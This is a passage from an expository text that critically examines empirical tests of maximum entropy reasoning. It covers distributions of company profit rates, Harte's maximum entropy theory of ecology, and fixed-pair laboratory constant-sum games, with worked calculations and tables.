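The curve is rounded at the top and falls exponentially further out on both sides. Scharfenaker (2019), in *Implications of Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium*, shows that it becomes a Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves back to back, as T approaches zero. If T and β both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed, it becomes a normal distribution. The curve is lopsided if μ differs from the actual average, a difference Scharfenaker interprets as mistaken expectations.

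### Fits to company accounts

In 1983, Emmanuel Farjoun and Moshé Machover used probabilistic reasoning to predict that profit rates would follow a gamma distribution, which in its usual form doesn't allow for losses. Scharfenaker and Semieniuk (2015), in *A Statistical Equilibrium Approach to the Distribution of Profit Rates*, tested this on more than 24,000 listed North American companies from 1962 to 2014. They instead found a shape close to the Laplace distribution, both for the whole economy and within industries. They then pointed out that MaxEnt gives the Laplace distribution when the average absolute deviation from the mean is fixed.

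Alfarano, Milaković and colleagues (2012), in *A Statistical Equilibrium Model of Competitive Firms*, had used a more general constraint, which fixes the average of |x − m|^α for a central rate m. The result is the Subbotin distribution:

f(x) ∝ exp(−(1/α) |(x − m)/σ|^α)

The distribution's three parameters are the centre m, the width σ and the shape α, which is 1 for a Laplace distribution and 2 for a normal one. The distribution was fitted to the profit rates of 623 American companies, excluding banks, that were listed in every year from 1980 to 2006. The estimated centre was 9.5%, and the estimated α was 0.94, with an uncertainty of 0.01.

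This is much closer to a Laplace distribution than to a normal one, but matches neither exactly. In 20 of the 27 years, each fitted separately, α was compatible with 1. If the distribution were exactly Laplace, we would expect to reject α = 1 at the 5% level in only one or two years, not seven, though tests on the same companies in successive years aren't independent.

Studying only survivors also removes the companies that failed. Across all 9,025 companies in Alfarano and colleagues' database, the distribution of profit rates was highly asymmetric, with much more weight below the central rate. Excluding failed companies may also have affected the results of *Distributional Properties of Corporate Profitability Measures* (Oh and Ouchi, 2018), which reports approximately Laplace profit rates for 1,095 long-lived Japanese companies between 1971 and 2012.

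Semieniuk and Scharfenaker (2014), in *A Bayesian Latent Variable Mixture Model for Filtering Firms' Profit Rates*, tried to avoid choosing companies by age or size. They used a statistical procedure to separate competitive "signal" from uncompetitive "noise", and kept 97% of the observations. The remaining profit rates followed a lopsided Laplace distribution. It became symmetric only after they restricted the sample to large companies, which brought the total discarded to 45% of the data.

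Scharfenaker and Foley fitted their own model, which has four free parameters (T, μ, γ and β), to the 285,698 observations in the North American data. They report that the fitted curve captures about 97% of the information in the observed distribution. This score is exp(−D), where D is the relative entropy of the observed frequencies from the fitted ones, so D is about 0.03 nats. A wrong model can also score highly on this measure. A fair-die model captures 99.3% of the information in Wolf's 20,000 throws, although those throws leave no doubt that the die was loaded.

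### Rival curves

Williams, Baek and colleagues (2016), in *Global evidence on the distribution of economic profit rates*, used a richer database and compared more curves. The Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the Laplace, fit best. The table shows how much the curves differ if half of all companies are within 4 percentage points of the central rate, roughly as in the American data. The last three columns give the share of companies further from that rate than the stated distance.

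| Distribution | Average one fixes | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Squared deviation | 9% | 0.07% | Almost none |
| Laplace | Absolute deviation | 18% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Cauchy | log(1 + (deviation/4)²) | 24% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

The Laplace and Cauchy distributions differ most in the tails, where the choice of which companies to include also matters most. A filter that removes 3% of the observations could therefore remove much of the evidence for a Cauchy distribution. As with incomes, each distribution maximises entropy under some constraint, so a better fit by either one can't count for or against the principle.

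Different measures of profit may also need different curves. *A Simple Law for the Distribution of Long-Term Profit* adds up listed companies' profits over 20 years and gets a very good fit with a four-parameter mixture of normal and log-normal distributions.

### Flexibility and evidence

The gamma distribution was the only prediction made before researchers saw these data, and it failed. Researchers introduced the constraint on absolute deviations after seeing the data. Scharfenaker now criticises that step in his own earlier work with Semieniuk, because they rationalised the Laplace shape without modelling how entry and exit produce it. He also objects that the constraint implies companies are as disappointed by high profits as by low ones, when they want the highest profit they can get.

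The newer model gives the constraint an economic meaning, but Scharfenaker concedes that the model is "highly flexible". It can match many single-peaked distributions, symmetric or lopsided. It has four parameters, one fewer than the asymmetric Subbotin distribution. If it fits equally well, it is the better summary of the data, but that wouldn't be evidence that companies behave as the model assumes.

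The main difficulty is that Scharfenaker and Foley observed profit rates but not entry and exit. They show that if the distribution of profit rates is the only constraint, MaxEnt makes entry and exit equally likely at every profit rate. The S-shaped response therefore appears in their results because they assumed it. The feedback constraint is also weaker than the explanation behind it. When T is close to zero and μ equals the average, it only limits the average absolute deviation, as the earlier constraint did. Anything that stops profit rates from spreading out would satisfy it, including managers cutting costs after a bad year without moving any capital.

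The distribution of profit rates has also changed over time. Davis and de Souza, in *Stylized facts on the evolution of profit rates in the U.S.*, document a striking widening of American profit rates after 1980, and Scharfenaker and Semieniuk found a surge in loss-making companies after the 1980s. Scharfenaker and Foley allow for equilibria that change slowly, and new parameters could fit both changes. But if the parameters can change whenever the data do, the claim that competition holds profits in equilibrium needs evidence beyond the model's fit.

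Company accounts could supply some of the evidence, because they record investment as well as profits. Researchers could estimate T from the distribution of profit rates alone, then check whether investment rises with profitability along the curve the model predicts for that value of T. The model also implies that profit rates should vary less in industries that are easy to enter.

Another test, based on Alfarano and colleagues' model, would follow companies over time. If random shocks are equally large at every profit rate, a Laplace distribution requires the pull towards the average to be equally strong at every distance. A company 20 percentage points above the average should then fall back no faster than one 5 points above it. In the models economists had generally used, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, which produces a normal distribution.

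Scharfenaker fitted the four-parameter model to about 3.5 million monthly observations of American shares from 1926 to 2018, with buying and selling in place of entry and exit. The estimated gap between investors' expected return and the actual average tended to peak before recessions. He treats this gap as a possible measure of speculation. Surveys that ask investors what returns they expect could be used to check whether it measures their expectations.

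## Species abundance in ecology

The maximum entropy theory of ecology, which the American ecologist John Harte and colleagues have developed since 2008, has no parameters fitted to the distributions it predicts, unlike economists' models of profit rates. For one group of organisms at one site, such as the trees in a forest plot, it starts from the area, the number of species, the number of individuals and their total metabolic rate (the energy they use per unit of time). From these totals it predicts how many species are rare or common, how body sizes vary, how size is related to abundance, and how the number of species grows with area. Any of these predictions could fail while the others succeed, which makes the theory easier to test than a single fitted curve.

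### From totals to distributions

Let S be the number of species, N the number of individuals and E their total metabolic rate, in units of the smallest individual's rate. The theory maximises the entropy of a joint distribution R(n, ε). Brummer and Newman (2019), in *Derivations of the Core Functions of the Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen species has n individuals, and that an individual chosen at random from the species with that abundance has metabolic rate ε. There are two constraints, besides the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

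Σₙ ∫ n R(n, ε) dε = N/S

Σₙ ∫ nε R(n, ε) dε = E/S

The first fixes the average number of individuals in a species, and the second fixes the average metabolic rate of a whole species. Lagrange's method gives

R(n, ε) = exp(−λ₁n − λ₂nε) / Z

To get the distribution of abundances, we integrate over ε. The integral of exp(−λ₂nε) from 1 upwards is exp(−λ₂n)/(λ₂n), so

P(n) ∝ xⁿ/n, where x = exp(−λ₁ − λ₂)

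This is the log-series, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1940s. It describes a community with many rare species and a few common ones. The factor 1/n comes from the integral over metabolic rates, although x depends only on N and S.

The theory handles area in a separate calculation. If a species has n₀ individuals in an area A₀, its expected number in a smaller area A is n₀A/A₀. The theory maximises the entropy of the probability distribution for the actual number, given that average. Combining the result with the log-series gives the expected number of species in the smaller area.

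### Sixteen species worked by hand

Suppose a forest plot has 200 trees of 16 species, with a total metabolic rate 1,800 times that of the smallest tree. The average species has 12.5 trees. If we ignore the upper limit on n, which makes little difference here, Σxⁿ equals x/(1 − x) and Σxⁿ/n equals −log(1 − x). The first constraint becomes

x / [−(1 − x) log(1 − x)] = 12.5

The solution is very close to x = 0.98, for which −log(1 − x) is 3.912. The expected number of species with a single tree is therefore

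16 × 0.98 / 3.912 = 4.0

In the same way, we expect 2.0 species with two trees and 1.3 with three.

The second constraint gives λ₂ = S/(E − N) = 16/1,600 = 0.01. Within a species of n trees, metabolic rates then follow an exponential distribution that starts at 1 and has an average of 1 + 100/n. The only tree of a species should have an average rate of 101, while the trees of a species with 50 members should average 3. If metabolic rate is proportional to the square of a tree's diameter, the lone tree should be about six times as thick as a typical tree of the common species. The theory predicts larger trees in rare species because it gives every species a roughly similar total energy use. The lone tree uses 101 units of energy, and the 50 trees together use 150.

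### Tests on abundance

White, Thibault and Xiao (2012) tested the predicted abundances on nearly 16,000 communities of birds, trees, butterflies and mammals. The only inputs at each site were the number of species and the number of individuals. Baldridge, Harris and colleagues (2016) used the same data in *An extensive comparison of species-abundance distribution models*, which lists 10,355 American forest plots, 2,769 breeding bird surveys, 1,999 Christmas bird counts, 400 butterfly counts, 220 forest transects and 103 mammal communities. Shoemaker, Locey and Lennon (2017) report in *A macroecological theory of microbial biodiversity* that the log-series often explained more than 90% of the variation in abundance and outperformed the lognormal.

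Scores like these compare the predicted and observed abundance of the most common species, then the second most common, and so on. Two lists sorted this way always resemble each other to some extent. In *Trivial and non-trivial applications of entropy maximization in ecology*, Haegeman and Loreau warn that even a trivial use of entropy maximisation can fit ecological data very well. They were replying to the ecologist Bill Shipley, who had helped introduce entropy methods to the study of species abundance. This criticism applies less to Harte's theory, because it predicts abundances from only two numbers per site. The score can also help detect a wrong curve, since the log-series prediction would explain only about 55% of the variation if the 16 species in our plot really followed an exponential distribution with the same average.

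The log-series did much worse on microbes. Shoemaker and colleagues compared how well four curves fit the abundances of bacteria and related organisms from more than 20,000 sites, including glaciers, hydrothermal vents and hospital rooms. The lognormal explained 94% of the variation in abundance, a power law 91% and the log-series only 64%. Microbiologists count gene sequences, not cells, and their samples probably combine several separate communities, so some of the difference may come from how they collect the data. Shoemaker and colleagues rejected the log-series but not Harte's theory as a whole, because the same method with different constraints can produce other curves.

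The University of Virginia reports that a team in its biology department analysed 30,000 data sets and found that the "powerbend" distribution accurately describes plant, animal and microbial communities. In this distribution, P(n) is proportional to xⁿ/nˢ, which is the log-series when s is 1. MaxEnt gives the powerbend if we fix both the average abundance and the average logarithm of abundance. But if researchers choose s to fit the abundances, the theory loses its main advantage, which was that it had no adjustable parameters.

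### Tests on body size

*A strong test of the Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology* (Xiao, McGlinn and White, 2013) tested four predictions together on 60 forest plots around the world, containing 379,022 trees of 1,943 species or presumed species. It used the square of each tree's diameter as a measure of its metabolic rate. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a negative score means the prediction was worse than always guessing the observed average.

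| Prediction | Score (R²) |
|---|---|
| Number of trees in each species | 0.96 |
| Sizes of all trees in the plot | 0.89 |
| Sizes of trees within a species | 0.15 |
| Average size in a species, given its abundance | −2.24 |

The last prediction scored below zero in all 60 plots. Common species tend to have slightly smaller trees, but the relationship is weak, and the difference is far smaller than that between 101 and 3 in our example. The predicted sizes within species scored below zero in 49 plots.

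Xiao and colleagues chose trees to give the theory a fair chance. The theory always predicts that the smallest individuals are the most numerous, but most animals stop growing at adult size, so their sizes cluster around a middle value. The theory predicted the distribution of sizes across all the trees in a plot well, but a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve fitted to the sizes, nearly always did better. That comparison is a little unfair, because the theory's prediction doesn't use the size data.

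One remedy that Xiao and colleagues suggest is to relax the constraints so that abundance and size are no longer linked. This is difficult because, in Harte's derivation, the successful prediction about abundance and the failed one about size come from the same term. The simplest change would be to fix the average of ε instead of the average of nε, which would give the solution exp(−λ₁n − λ₂ε)/Z. Size would then be independent of abundance, but the factor 1/n would disappear, and we would lose the log-series, which is the theory's best result.

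### Disturbed sites

The theory also does worse in communities that are changing quickly, according to evidence reviewed in *DynaMETE* (Harte, Umemura and Brush, 2021). Moth abundances at Rothamsted, an English research station, follow a log-series in less disturbed places and a lognormal, with fewer rare species, in more disturbed ones. In a Californian pine forest, the relationship between area and number of species departed markedly from the prediction after a fire, but not at a site that hadn't burned for decades. An alpine plant community moved further from the predictions during several years of drought. In Hawaii, insects and other arthropods depart from the predictions at younger sites, where new species are forming faster, but not at older ones.

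The comparisons with undisturbed control sites are the most convincing part of this evidence, but disturbance doesn't change all communities in the same way. The moths' abundances shifted towards a lognormal distribution, while the alpine plants' shifted towards a geometric distribution, which is the exponential for whole numbers. Ecologists have also claimed that disturbance turns a lognormal into a steep log-series, but that claim has little support. Researchers could also explain away any failed prediction by calling the site disturbed. To avoid that, they should classify sites before looking at the abundances, for example by whether earlier censuses show the totals changing.

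Harte and colleagues' response was a dynamic version of the theory, which adds constraints on how fast S, N and E are changing. These rates come from an explicit model of births, deaths, growth and immigration. The number of individuals in a species, for instance, changes at the rate

f(n, ε) = (b − dE/E_c) n/ε^(1/3) + mn/N

Here b and d set the birth and death rates, m is the rate of immigration, and E_c limits the metabolic rate the site can support. The average of f over all species, multiplied by S, must equal the rate of change of N. Similar functions h and q determine the changes in E and S, and the solution becomes

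R(n, ε) = exp(−λ₁n − λ₂nε − λ₃f − λ₄h − λ₅q) / Z

The calculation proceeds in small time steps. At each step, the current distribution determines how fast the totals change, and the new totals and their rates of change determine the next distribution. If nothing is changing, λ₃, λ₄ and λ₅ are zero and the theory reduces to the original one.

Harte and colleagues applied this to a forest like the one on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where the number of tree species has been falling. They raised the death rate and lowered the rates of immigration and growth. In the model, the number of species then fell steadily, the number of trees fell and partly recovered, and the total metabolic rate changed little. Censuses of the island from 1985 to 2015 show the same pattern, which is encouraging, but they didn't attempt a detailed comparison because their calculation was a first approximation. The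 forest model also has seven parameters describing rates and limits, and they chose which to change. If the model succeeds, much of its success will be due to its assumptions about births and deaths.

The dynamic theory yields a new prediction for stable ecosystems, that productivity should be proportional to B^(3/4) S^(1/4), apart from a logarithmic term that depends on N and S. Here B is total biomass, S is the number of species and N is the number of individuals. With the numbers of species and trees on Barro Colorado, doubling the biomass would raise productivity by 68%, and doubling the number of species would raise it by about 11%. *An equation of state unifies diversity, productivity, abundance and biomass* (2022) calls for far more testing of this relationship. It also tentatively suggests why a theory without biological mechanisms might work. In a stable ecosystem, species survive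 in many different ways, but each way is good enough for them to coexist, so the differences may not affect the overall pattern. Disturbance changes which ways are good enough, and the theory should then fail.

### What to count as equally likely

Haegeman and Etienne (2010), in *Entropy maximization and the spatial distribution of species*, object that the result of maximising entropy depends on which configurations we count, how we impose the constraints and the scale at which we apply the method. Their example is how a single species is spread over space. Suppose a plot contains ten trees of one species, and we want to know how many are in its western half. Harte's theory gives equal starting weight to every number from 0 to 10. These weights already satisfy the constraint that the expected number is 5, so maximising entropy leaves them unchanged, and the chance that all ten trees are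 in the western half is 1/11, or 9%. If we instead treat each tree as equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, that chance is 0.1%. Trees of the same species often grow in clumps, which favours the first way of counting, but we know this from observing trees, not from maximising entropy.

The predictions also depend on the scale at which we apply Harte's rule. Suppose a species has 100 trees and we want the chance that none of them is in a given quarter of the plot. Applying the rule directly to the quarter gives 3.5%. Applying it to a half, and then to half of that half, gives 5.1%. But Harte and colleagues point out that, for Barro Colorado, such choices hardly change the predicted relationship between area and number of species.

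They can make a large difference to abundances. Harte's theory gives equal weight to equal ranges of ε, the metabolic rate of an individual. We could equally well describe each species by its total metabolic rate, e = nε. The constraints would still fix the averages of n and e. But the integral of exp(−λ₂e) from e = n upwards is exp(−λ₂n)/λ₂, without the factor 1/n, so abundances would follow a geometric distribution. For the plot with 16 species and 200 trees, the expected numbers of species are:

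| Trees in the species | 1 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 11–50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on individual rates | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Equal weights on species totals | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 0.2 |

Brummer and Newman say that measuring metabolic rates relative to the smallest individual removes the need for a reference measure. This fixes the unit, but a modeller must still choose whether to give equal weights to the rates of individuals or to those of species.

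The fullest exchange on this problem was between Harte and another critic, Favretti. In *Remarks on the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2017), Favretti found a second maximum entropy model that uses the same information as Harte's but makes different predictions. He argued that his model was the correct one because it follows from counting microscopic states. Harte replied in *Maximum Entropy and Theory Construction* (2018) that a theorist decides how to define a theory's basic quantities, and that whether the theory is right must ultimately be settled by testing it against nature. In *Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology* (2018), Favretti conceded that his own solution doesn't fit the data, and took this as a sign that relevant information was missing. But he denied that a good fit shows Harte's procedure to be consistent, since a series of arbitrary steps could also lead to a curve that ecologists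 already knew to work.

Harte's reply is a good defence of an empirical theory, because scientists may define their quantities however they like if they then test the predictions. But Harte can't rely on this defence and also present the log-series as the least biased inference from the totals, because someone who had the same totals but defined the quantities differently would infer a different distribution.

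A more direct route to the log-series makes the choice of weights explicit. *The statistical mechanics of community assembly and species distribution* (2010) describes starting with weights proportional to 1/n and minimising relative entropy with only the average abundance fixed. This gives xⁿ/n without involving energy. In *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity*, Pueyo, He and Zillio (2007) argued for these weights, which Jaynes recommended for a quantity of unknown scale. *Invariance in ecological pattern* makes the general point that there is no prior reason to measure randomness on the same scale as the observations. This route also makes no predictions about body size, so it avoids the ones that failed.

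### The log-series without entropy

Neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book, also predicts a log-series. It assumes that individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing and dying. Suppose each individual gives birth at rate b and dies at a slightly higher rate d, and new species arrive as single individuals. In a steady state, as many species grow from n to n + 1 individuals as shrink from n + 1 to n:

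bn P(n) = d(n + 1) P(n + 1)

So nP(n) is multiplied by b/d each time n increases by one, and P(n) is proportional to (b/d)ⁿ/n, which is the log-series with x = b/d. The abundances in our plot would arise if there were 98 births for every 100 deaths, with new arrivals making up the difference.

A log-series therefore doesn't show that a community maximises entropy, and it is difficult even to establish that a community follows one. Baldridge and colleagues added fish, reptiles, amphibians, beetles and arachnids to the earlier data, bringing the total to 16,209 communities. They compared the log-series with the lognormal, a power law and the negative binomial, which represents several neutral models. With a penalty for extra parameters, the log-series was the best choice in 69% of communities, but never decisively. Without it, the lognormal and negative binomial fitted slightly better on average.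 They concluded that abundances alone are usually not enough to distinguish between the statistical processes that might produce them, let alone the biological ones.

Pueyo and colleagues used MaxEnt to explain why neutral theory works despite its unrealistic assumptions. They allowed species to differ in any way, and found that neutral models are a small part of a very large family of models that produce the same patterns. This is a more modest use of entropy than Harte's, and it fits the evidence better. *Reinterpreting Maximum Entropy in Ecology* (2017) similarly proposes that ecologists with a mechanistic model use the data needed to fit its parameters as constraints for MaxEnt, then see whether the model predicts anything better than MaxEnt does. If it doesn't, the pattern doesn't support the mechanism. This also explains why these particular totals are fixed, since the model under test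 determines the constraints.

Predictions about size offer a better chance of telling the theories apart. If trees of every species also grow in the same way, a neutral model predicts no relationship between a species' abundance and the average size of its trees. The relationship in the 60 forest plots was weak, which is closer to this prediction than to the steep decline predicted by Harte's theory.

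## Laboratory games between fixed pairs

In laboratory games, researchers set the payoffs and record every choice, so they don't have to guess which companies are missing from the data or which forests have been disturbed. *Test the Principle of Maximum Entropy in Constant Sum 2×2 Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) studied eleven games in which fixed pairs of people played each other for hundreds of rounds. Overall, the observed entropies were 99.8% of the predicted maximum. However, the prediction was narrower than it sounds, and entropy is a poor measure of its success.

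### Games with no stable choice

In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do, so one can gain only at the other's expense. In matching pennies, for example, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If one player's choices follow a pattern, the other can use it to win more often.

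Ten of the eleven games came from Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*. In each, a row player chooses up or down while a column player chooses left or right. In game 1, the row player has these chances of winning 4 cents in a round:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 77% | 35% |
| Down | 8% | 48% |

The column player's chance is 100% minus the row player's. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the row player always goes up, the column player should go right. The row player should then switch to down, the column player to left, and the row player back to up.

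In a mixed strategy equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other nothing to gain by changing. If the row player goes up with probability p, left and right are equally good for the column player when

77p + 8(1 − p) = 35p + 48(1 − p)

so p is 40/82, or 49%. In the same way, up and down are equally good for the row player when the column player goes left with probability q, where

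77q + 35(1 − q) = 8q + 48(1 − q)

so q is 13/82, or 16%. The row player then wins 41.7% of the rounds.

Earlier experimenters had picked their own games and disagreed about whether people play like this. Erev and colleagues therefore drew the four chances at random and kept only games whose only equilibrium was mixed. Nine pairs played each of the ten games, three each in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh. Every pair played 500 rounds. The players knew the chances, and after every round each learned what the other had chosen.

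### Predicted and observed entropies

Xu and colleagues added a game of matching pennies, which 12 pairs played for 300 rounds at Zhejiang University in China. For each game, they took the overall shares of up and left choices from the data and calculated the highest entropy that the four combinations of choices could have with those shares. As with the café's orders for coffee and cake, entropy is highest when the probability of each combination is the product of the shares of its two choices.

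| Game | Up | Left | Predicted entropy (bits) | Observed entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1% | 31.8% | 1.877 | 1.862 |
| 2 | 84.0% | 36.0% | 1.576 | 1.577 |
| 3 | 58.3% | 22.2% | 1.730 | 1.738 |
| 4 | 27.4% | 50.2% | 1.847 | 1.847 |
| 5 | 37.8% | 32.0% | 1.861 | 1.862 |
| 6 | 63.8% | 41.0% | 1.921 | 1.920 |
| 7 | 29.5% | 52.2% | 1.870 | 1.849 |
| 8 | 40.0% | 22.6% | 1.741 | 1.740 |
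| 9 | 56.2% | 44.9% | 1.981 | 1.981 |
| 10 | 32.0% | 20.2% | 1.624 | 1.609 |
| 11 (matching pennies) | 51.2% | 51.4% | 1.999 | 1.999 |

The ratio of observed to predicted entropy was 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.995 to 1.001. Regressing one on the other gave a slope of 1.000. Xu and colleagues concluded that this kind of game "fits the Principle of Maximum Entropy very well" and described their work as the first test of the principle on people interacting in a laboratory.

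Three of the observed entropies are higher than the predicted maximum, which is impossible. In games 2 and 5 the excess is 0.001 and probably comes from rounding, but in game 3 the prediction is wrong. The row players' choices have an entropy of 0.980 bits and the column players' 0.764, which add up to 1.744, not 1.730. The predictions for games 7 and 10 are also slightly too low and should be 1.874 and 1.631. With these corrections the ratio falls to 0.997, so the errors have little effect on the main result, but they hide part of the gap in games 3, 7 and 10.

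### One number left to predict

Once the shares of up and left choices are known, the only number still to be predicted is how often the two occur together. The test is therefore whether the two players' choices are independent, and the gap between predicted and observed entropy is the mutual information between those choices.

This also explains the regression. Predicted entropy varies from about 1.6 to 2.0 bits because players mixed their choices more evenly in some games than in others. Observed entropy depends on the same shares, so it varies too. If the players' choices had a correlation of 0.15 in every game, all the points would lie about 0.016 bits below the diagonal and the slope would still be close to 1.

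Xu and Wang (2012), in *Test MaxEnt in Social Strategy Transitions with Experimental Two-Person Constant Sum 2×2*, published how often each combination occurred, so we can test independence directly. Their totals leave out one round per pair because they were studying moves from one round to the next. Game 1 then has 4,491 rounds:

| | Observed | Predicted by MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|
| Up and left | 994 | 843 |
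| Up and right | 1,659 | 1,810 |
| Down and left | 433 | 584 |
| Down and right | 1,405 | 1,254 |

Up and left came together in 151 more rounds than expected under independent choice, a correlation of about 0.15. This lowers the entropy by only 0.016 bits, or 0.011 nats. But if we treat the rounds as separate observations, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × 4,491 × 0.011, or about 99, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The test therefore decisively rejects independence, even though the game's entropy was 99% of its maximum.

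The correlation also raised the row players' average chance of winning. It was 45.8% with the observed combinations of moves, and would have been 43.0% if the same players had chosen up and left just as often but independently. The difference amounts to about 14 extra wins over 500 rounds.

### Why entropy hides correlation

Entropy is flat near its maximum, so a small departure from independence lowers it very little. For a small correlation c, the loss is about 0.72c² bits, which means that halving the correlation cuts the loss to a quarter. In matching pennies, if both players choose heads half the time, the figures are:

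| Correlation | Rounds in which the coins match | Entropy (bits) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.000 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.993 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.971 | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.934 | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.811 | 90.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.000 | 50% |

A player who won 65% of the rounds would be predicting the opponent remarkably well, yet the entropy would still be 97% of its maximum. If one player always knew what the other was about to do, the entropy would fall only to half its maximum. Xu and colleagues discuss a theoretical bargaining example in which one side has private information and wins 60% of the time. The entropy is 1.97 bits, or 98.5% of the 2-bit maximum, which is about the same as the average for pairs in several of their games.

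So a score of 95% or 99% doesn't show whether two people chose independently. The correlation itself, or a comparison of predicted and observed counts, would be a better measure of fit. In *Measurement and Application of Entropy Production Rate in Human Subject Social Interaction*, Xu and Wang (2011) had the same problem. They could not reject random play using entropy, but they could using a measure based on changes from round to round.

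### Pair by pair

Combining the data from nine pairs can distort the result, because people in different pairs never played each other. Xu and colleagues also published the entropy of each pair. On average, pairs reached between 95.4% and 99.8% of their maximum entropy, depending on the game. One pair in game 1 had an entropy of 1.519 bits, 77% of its maximum of 1.965 bits, which implies a correlation of around 0.7.

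For a pair that played 500 rounds, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 693 times the gap in bits, so any gap above 0.0055 bits fails the test. The statistic for the pair just mentioned is 309. The table gives the results for pooled and separate pairs. The published entropies have only three decimals, so a few pairs near the threshold could either pass or fail.

| Game | Correlation, pairs pooled | Statistic, pairs pooled | Pairs that fail separately |
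|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 99 | 4 of 9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 2 of 9 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 37 | 4 of 9 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 7 of 9 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 5 of 9 |
| 6 | −0.04 | 6.1 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | −0.19 | 156 | 4 of 9 |
| 8 | −0.06 | 15 | 3 of 9 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 5 of 9 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 140 | 3 of 9 |
| 11 | −0.02 | 0.8 | 1 of 12 |

About 41 of the 90 pairs in the first ten games failed the test, compared with the four or five we would expect if everyone had chosen independently. Only matching pennies looks like independent play at both levels.

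Game 4 passes easily when we pool the pairs, although seven of its nine pairs fail. Up may have gone with left in some pairs and with right in others, and such correlations cancel when we add the counts. Pooling can also create a correlation that no pair has. Suppose that in one pair, one player chooses up 80% of the time and the other independently chooses left 80% of the time, while in another pair both rates are 20%. The pooled counts then have a correlation of 0.36.

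The same thing can happen within a pair if both players' habits change over time. Erev and colleagues had single pairs play thirty other games and reported their choices in blocks of 100 rounds. In one pair, the row player chose up in 52% of rounds in the first block, then 17%, 76%, 19% and 0%, while the column player chose left in 58%, 66%, 21%, 80% and 100%. Even if the two chose independently within every block, their choices over all 500 rounds would have a correlation of −0.30. A failed test therefore doesn't show that players were responding to each other from one round to the next.

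The test also assumes that rounds are independent, and they weren't. In game 1, row players repeated their previous choice 78% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if rounds were independent draws from the pooled frequencies. Column players did so 71% of the time, compared with an expected 57%. Part of this extra repetition reflects lasting differences between pairs. Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016) describe such links between successive choices as a common finding in experiments of this kind in *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*.

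When both players tend to repeat their previous choices, chance alone produces larger correlations, so the thresholds above are too strict. If each choice in game 1 depended only on the same player's previous choice, the effective number of rounds would fall by about a third, and the statistic would fall from 99 to about 68. Even if this repetition halved the effective number of rounds for every pair, about 35 of the 90 pairs would still fail.

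Maximum entropy therefore does not describe these players exactly, but it is quite a good approximation. The typical pair had a correlation of only about 0.08, and in all eleven games the predicted share of every combination was within 4.3 percentage points of the pooled data. Someone who knew only how often people went up and left could have estimated the combinations well by assuming independence. That supports using maximum entropy as a rule for reasoning from limited information, although the situation is artificial, since anyone who recorded both players' choices would normally have the combinations too.

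### Unpredictability without entropy

Game theory already gives a reason for players in these games to choose independently. In a constant-sum game, an opponent who can predict a player's choice can exploit it. In the mixed strategy equilibrium, both players choose randomly and independently, so we can't infer from near-independence whether the players were drawn towards maximum entropy or were just trying not to lose.

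Equilibrium also predicts how often each player makes each choice, but it predicts this poorly. In *Minimax across a population of games*, Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016) re-examined the same ten games and 90 pairs. A statistical test rejected the equilibrium probabilities for the four combinations of choices in every game and for every pair. The errors were larger in games where the equilibrium was further from an even split.

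Xu and colleagues took these frequencies as given, so their version of MaxEnt couldn't get them wrong. To test MaxEnt on the frequencies, we would have to use it to predict them from the payoffs. With no information about payoffs, MaxEnt predicts 50% for every choice. The root-mean-square error of that prediction over the 20 frequencies is 18 percentage points, slightly better than the 19 points for equilibrium.

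The quantal response formula, which Wolpert and colleagues derived by maximising entropy for a given expected payoff, uses the payoffs as well. For game 1, with T as the temperature in percentage points of winning chance, it gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(82q − 13)/T))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(40 − 82p)/T))

Up is better than down for the row player by 82q − 13, and left is better than right for the column player by 40 − 82p. The table uses a temperature of 20 points in every game, and each cell gives the percentages of up and left choices.

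| Game | Observed | Equilibrium | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59, 32 | 49, 16 | 67, 33 |
| 2 | 84, 36 | 99, 79 | 81, 36 |
| 3 | 58, 22 | 23, 13 | 58, 22 |
| 4 | 27, 50 | 39, 45 | 47, 53 |
| 5 | 38, 32 | 47, 21 | 35, 33 |
| 6 | 64, 41 | 83, 67 | 65, 40 |
| 7 | 30, 52 | 22, 85 | 29, 46 |
| 8 | 40, 23 | 23, 26 | 52, 28 |
| 9 | 56, 45 | 65, 51 | 60, 43 |
| 10 | 32, 20 | 24, 33 | 45, 29 |

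The average error falls to about 7 points. This is more impressive than the ratio of 0.998, because one adjustable number, the temperature, accounts for most of the variation in twenty frequencies. It isn't a forecast, because nobody fixed the temperature before seeing these games. It also doesn't show that entropy explains the result, because some kinds of random error in judging payoffs lead to the same formula.

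Erev and colleagues show how to run a fairer test. They set the parameters of several learning models using the thirty other games, then predicted the ten. They measured each model's value by asking how many pairs one would have to watch playing a game to predict a new pair equally well. If S² is the variance between players in the same role and M is the model's mean squared error, the answer is

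S² / (M − S²)

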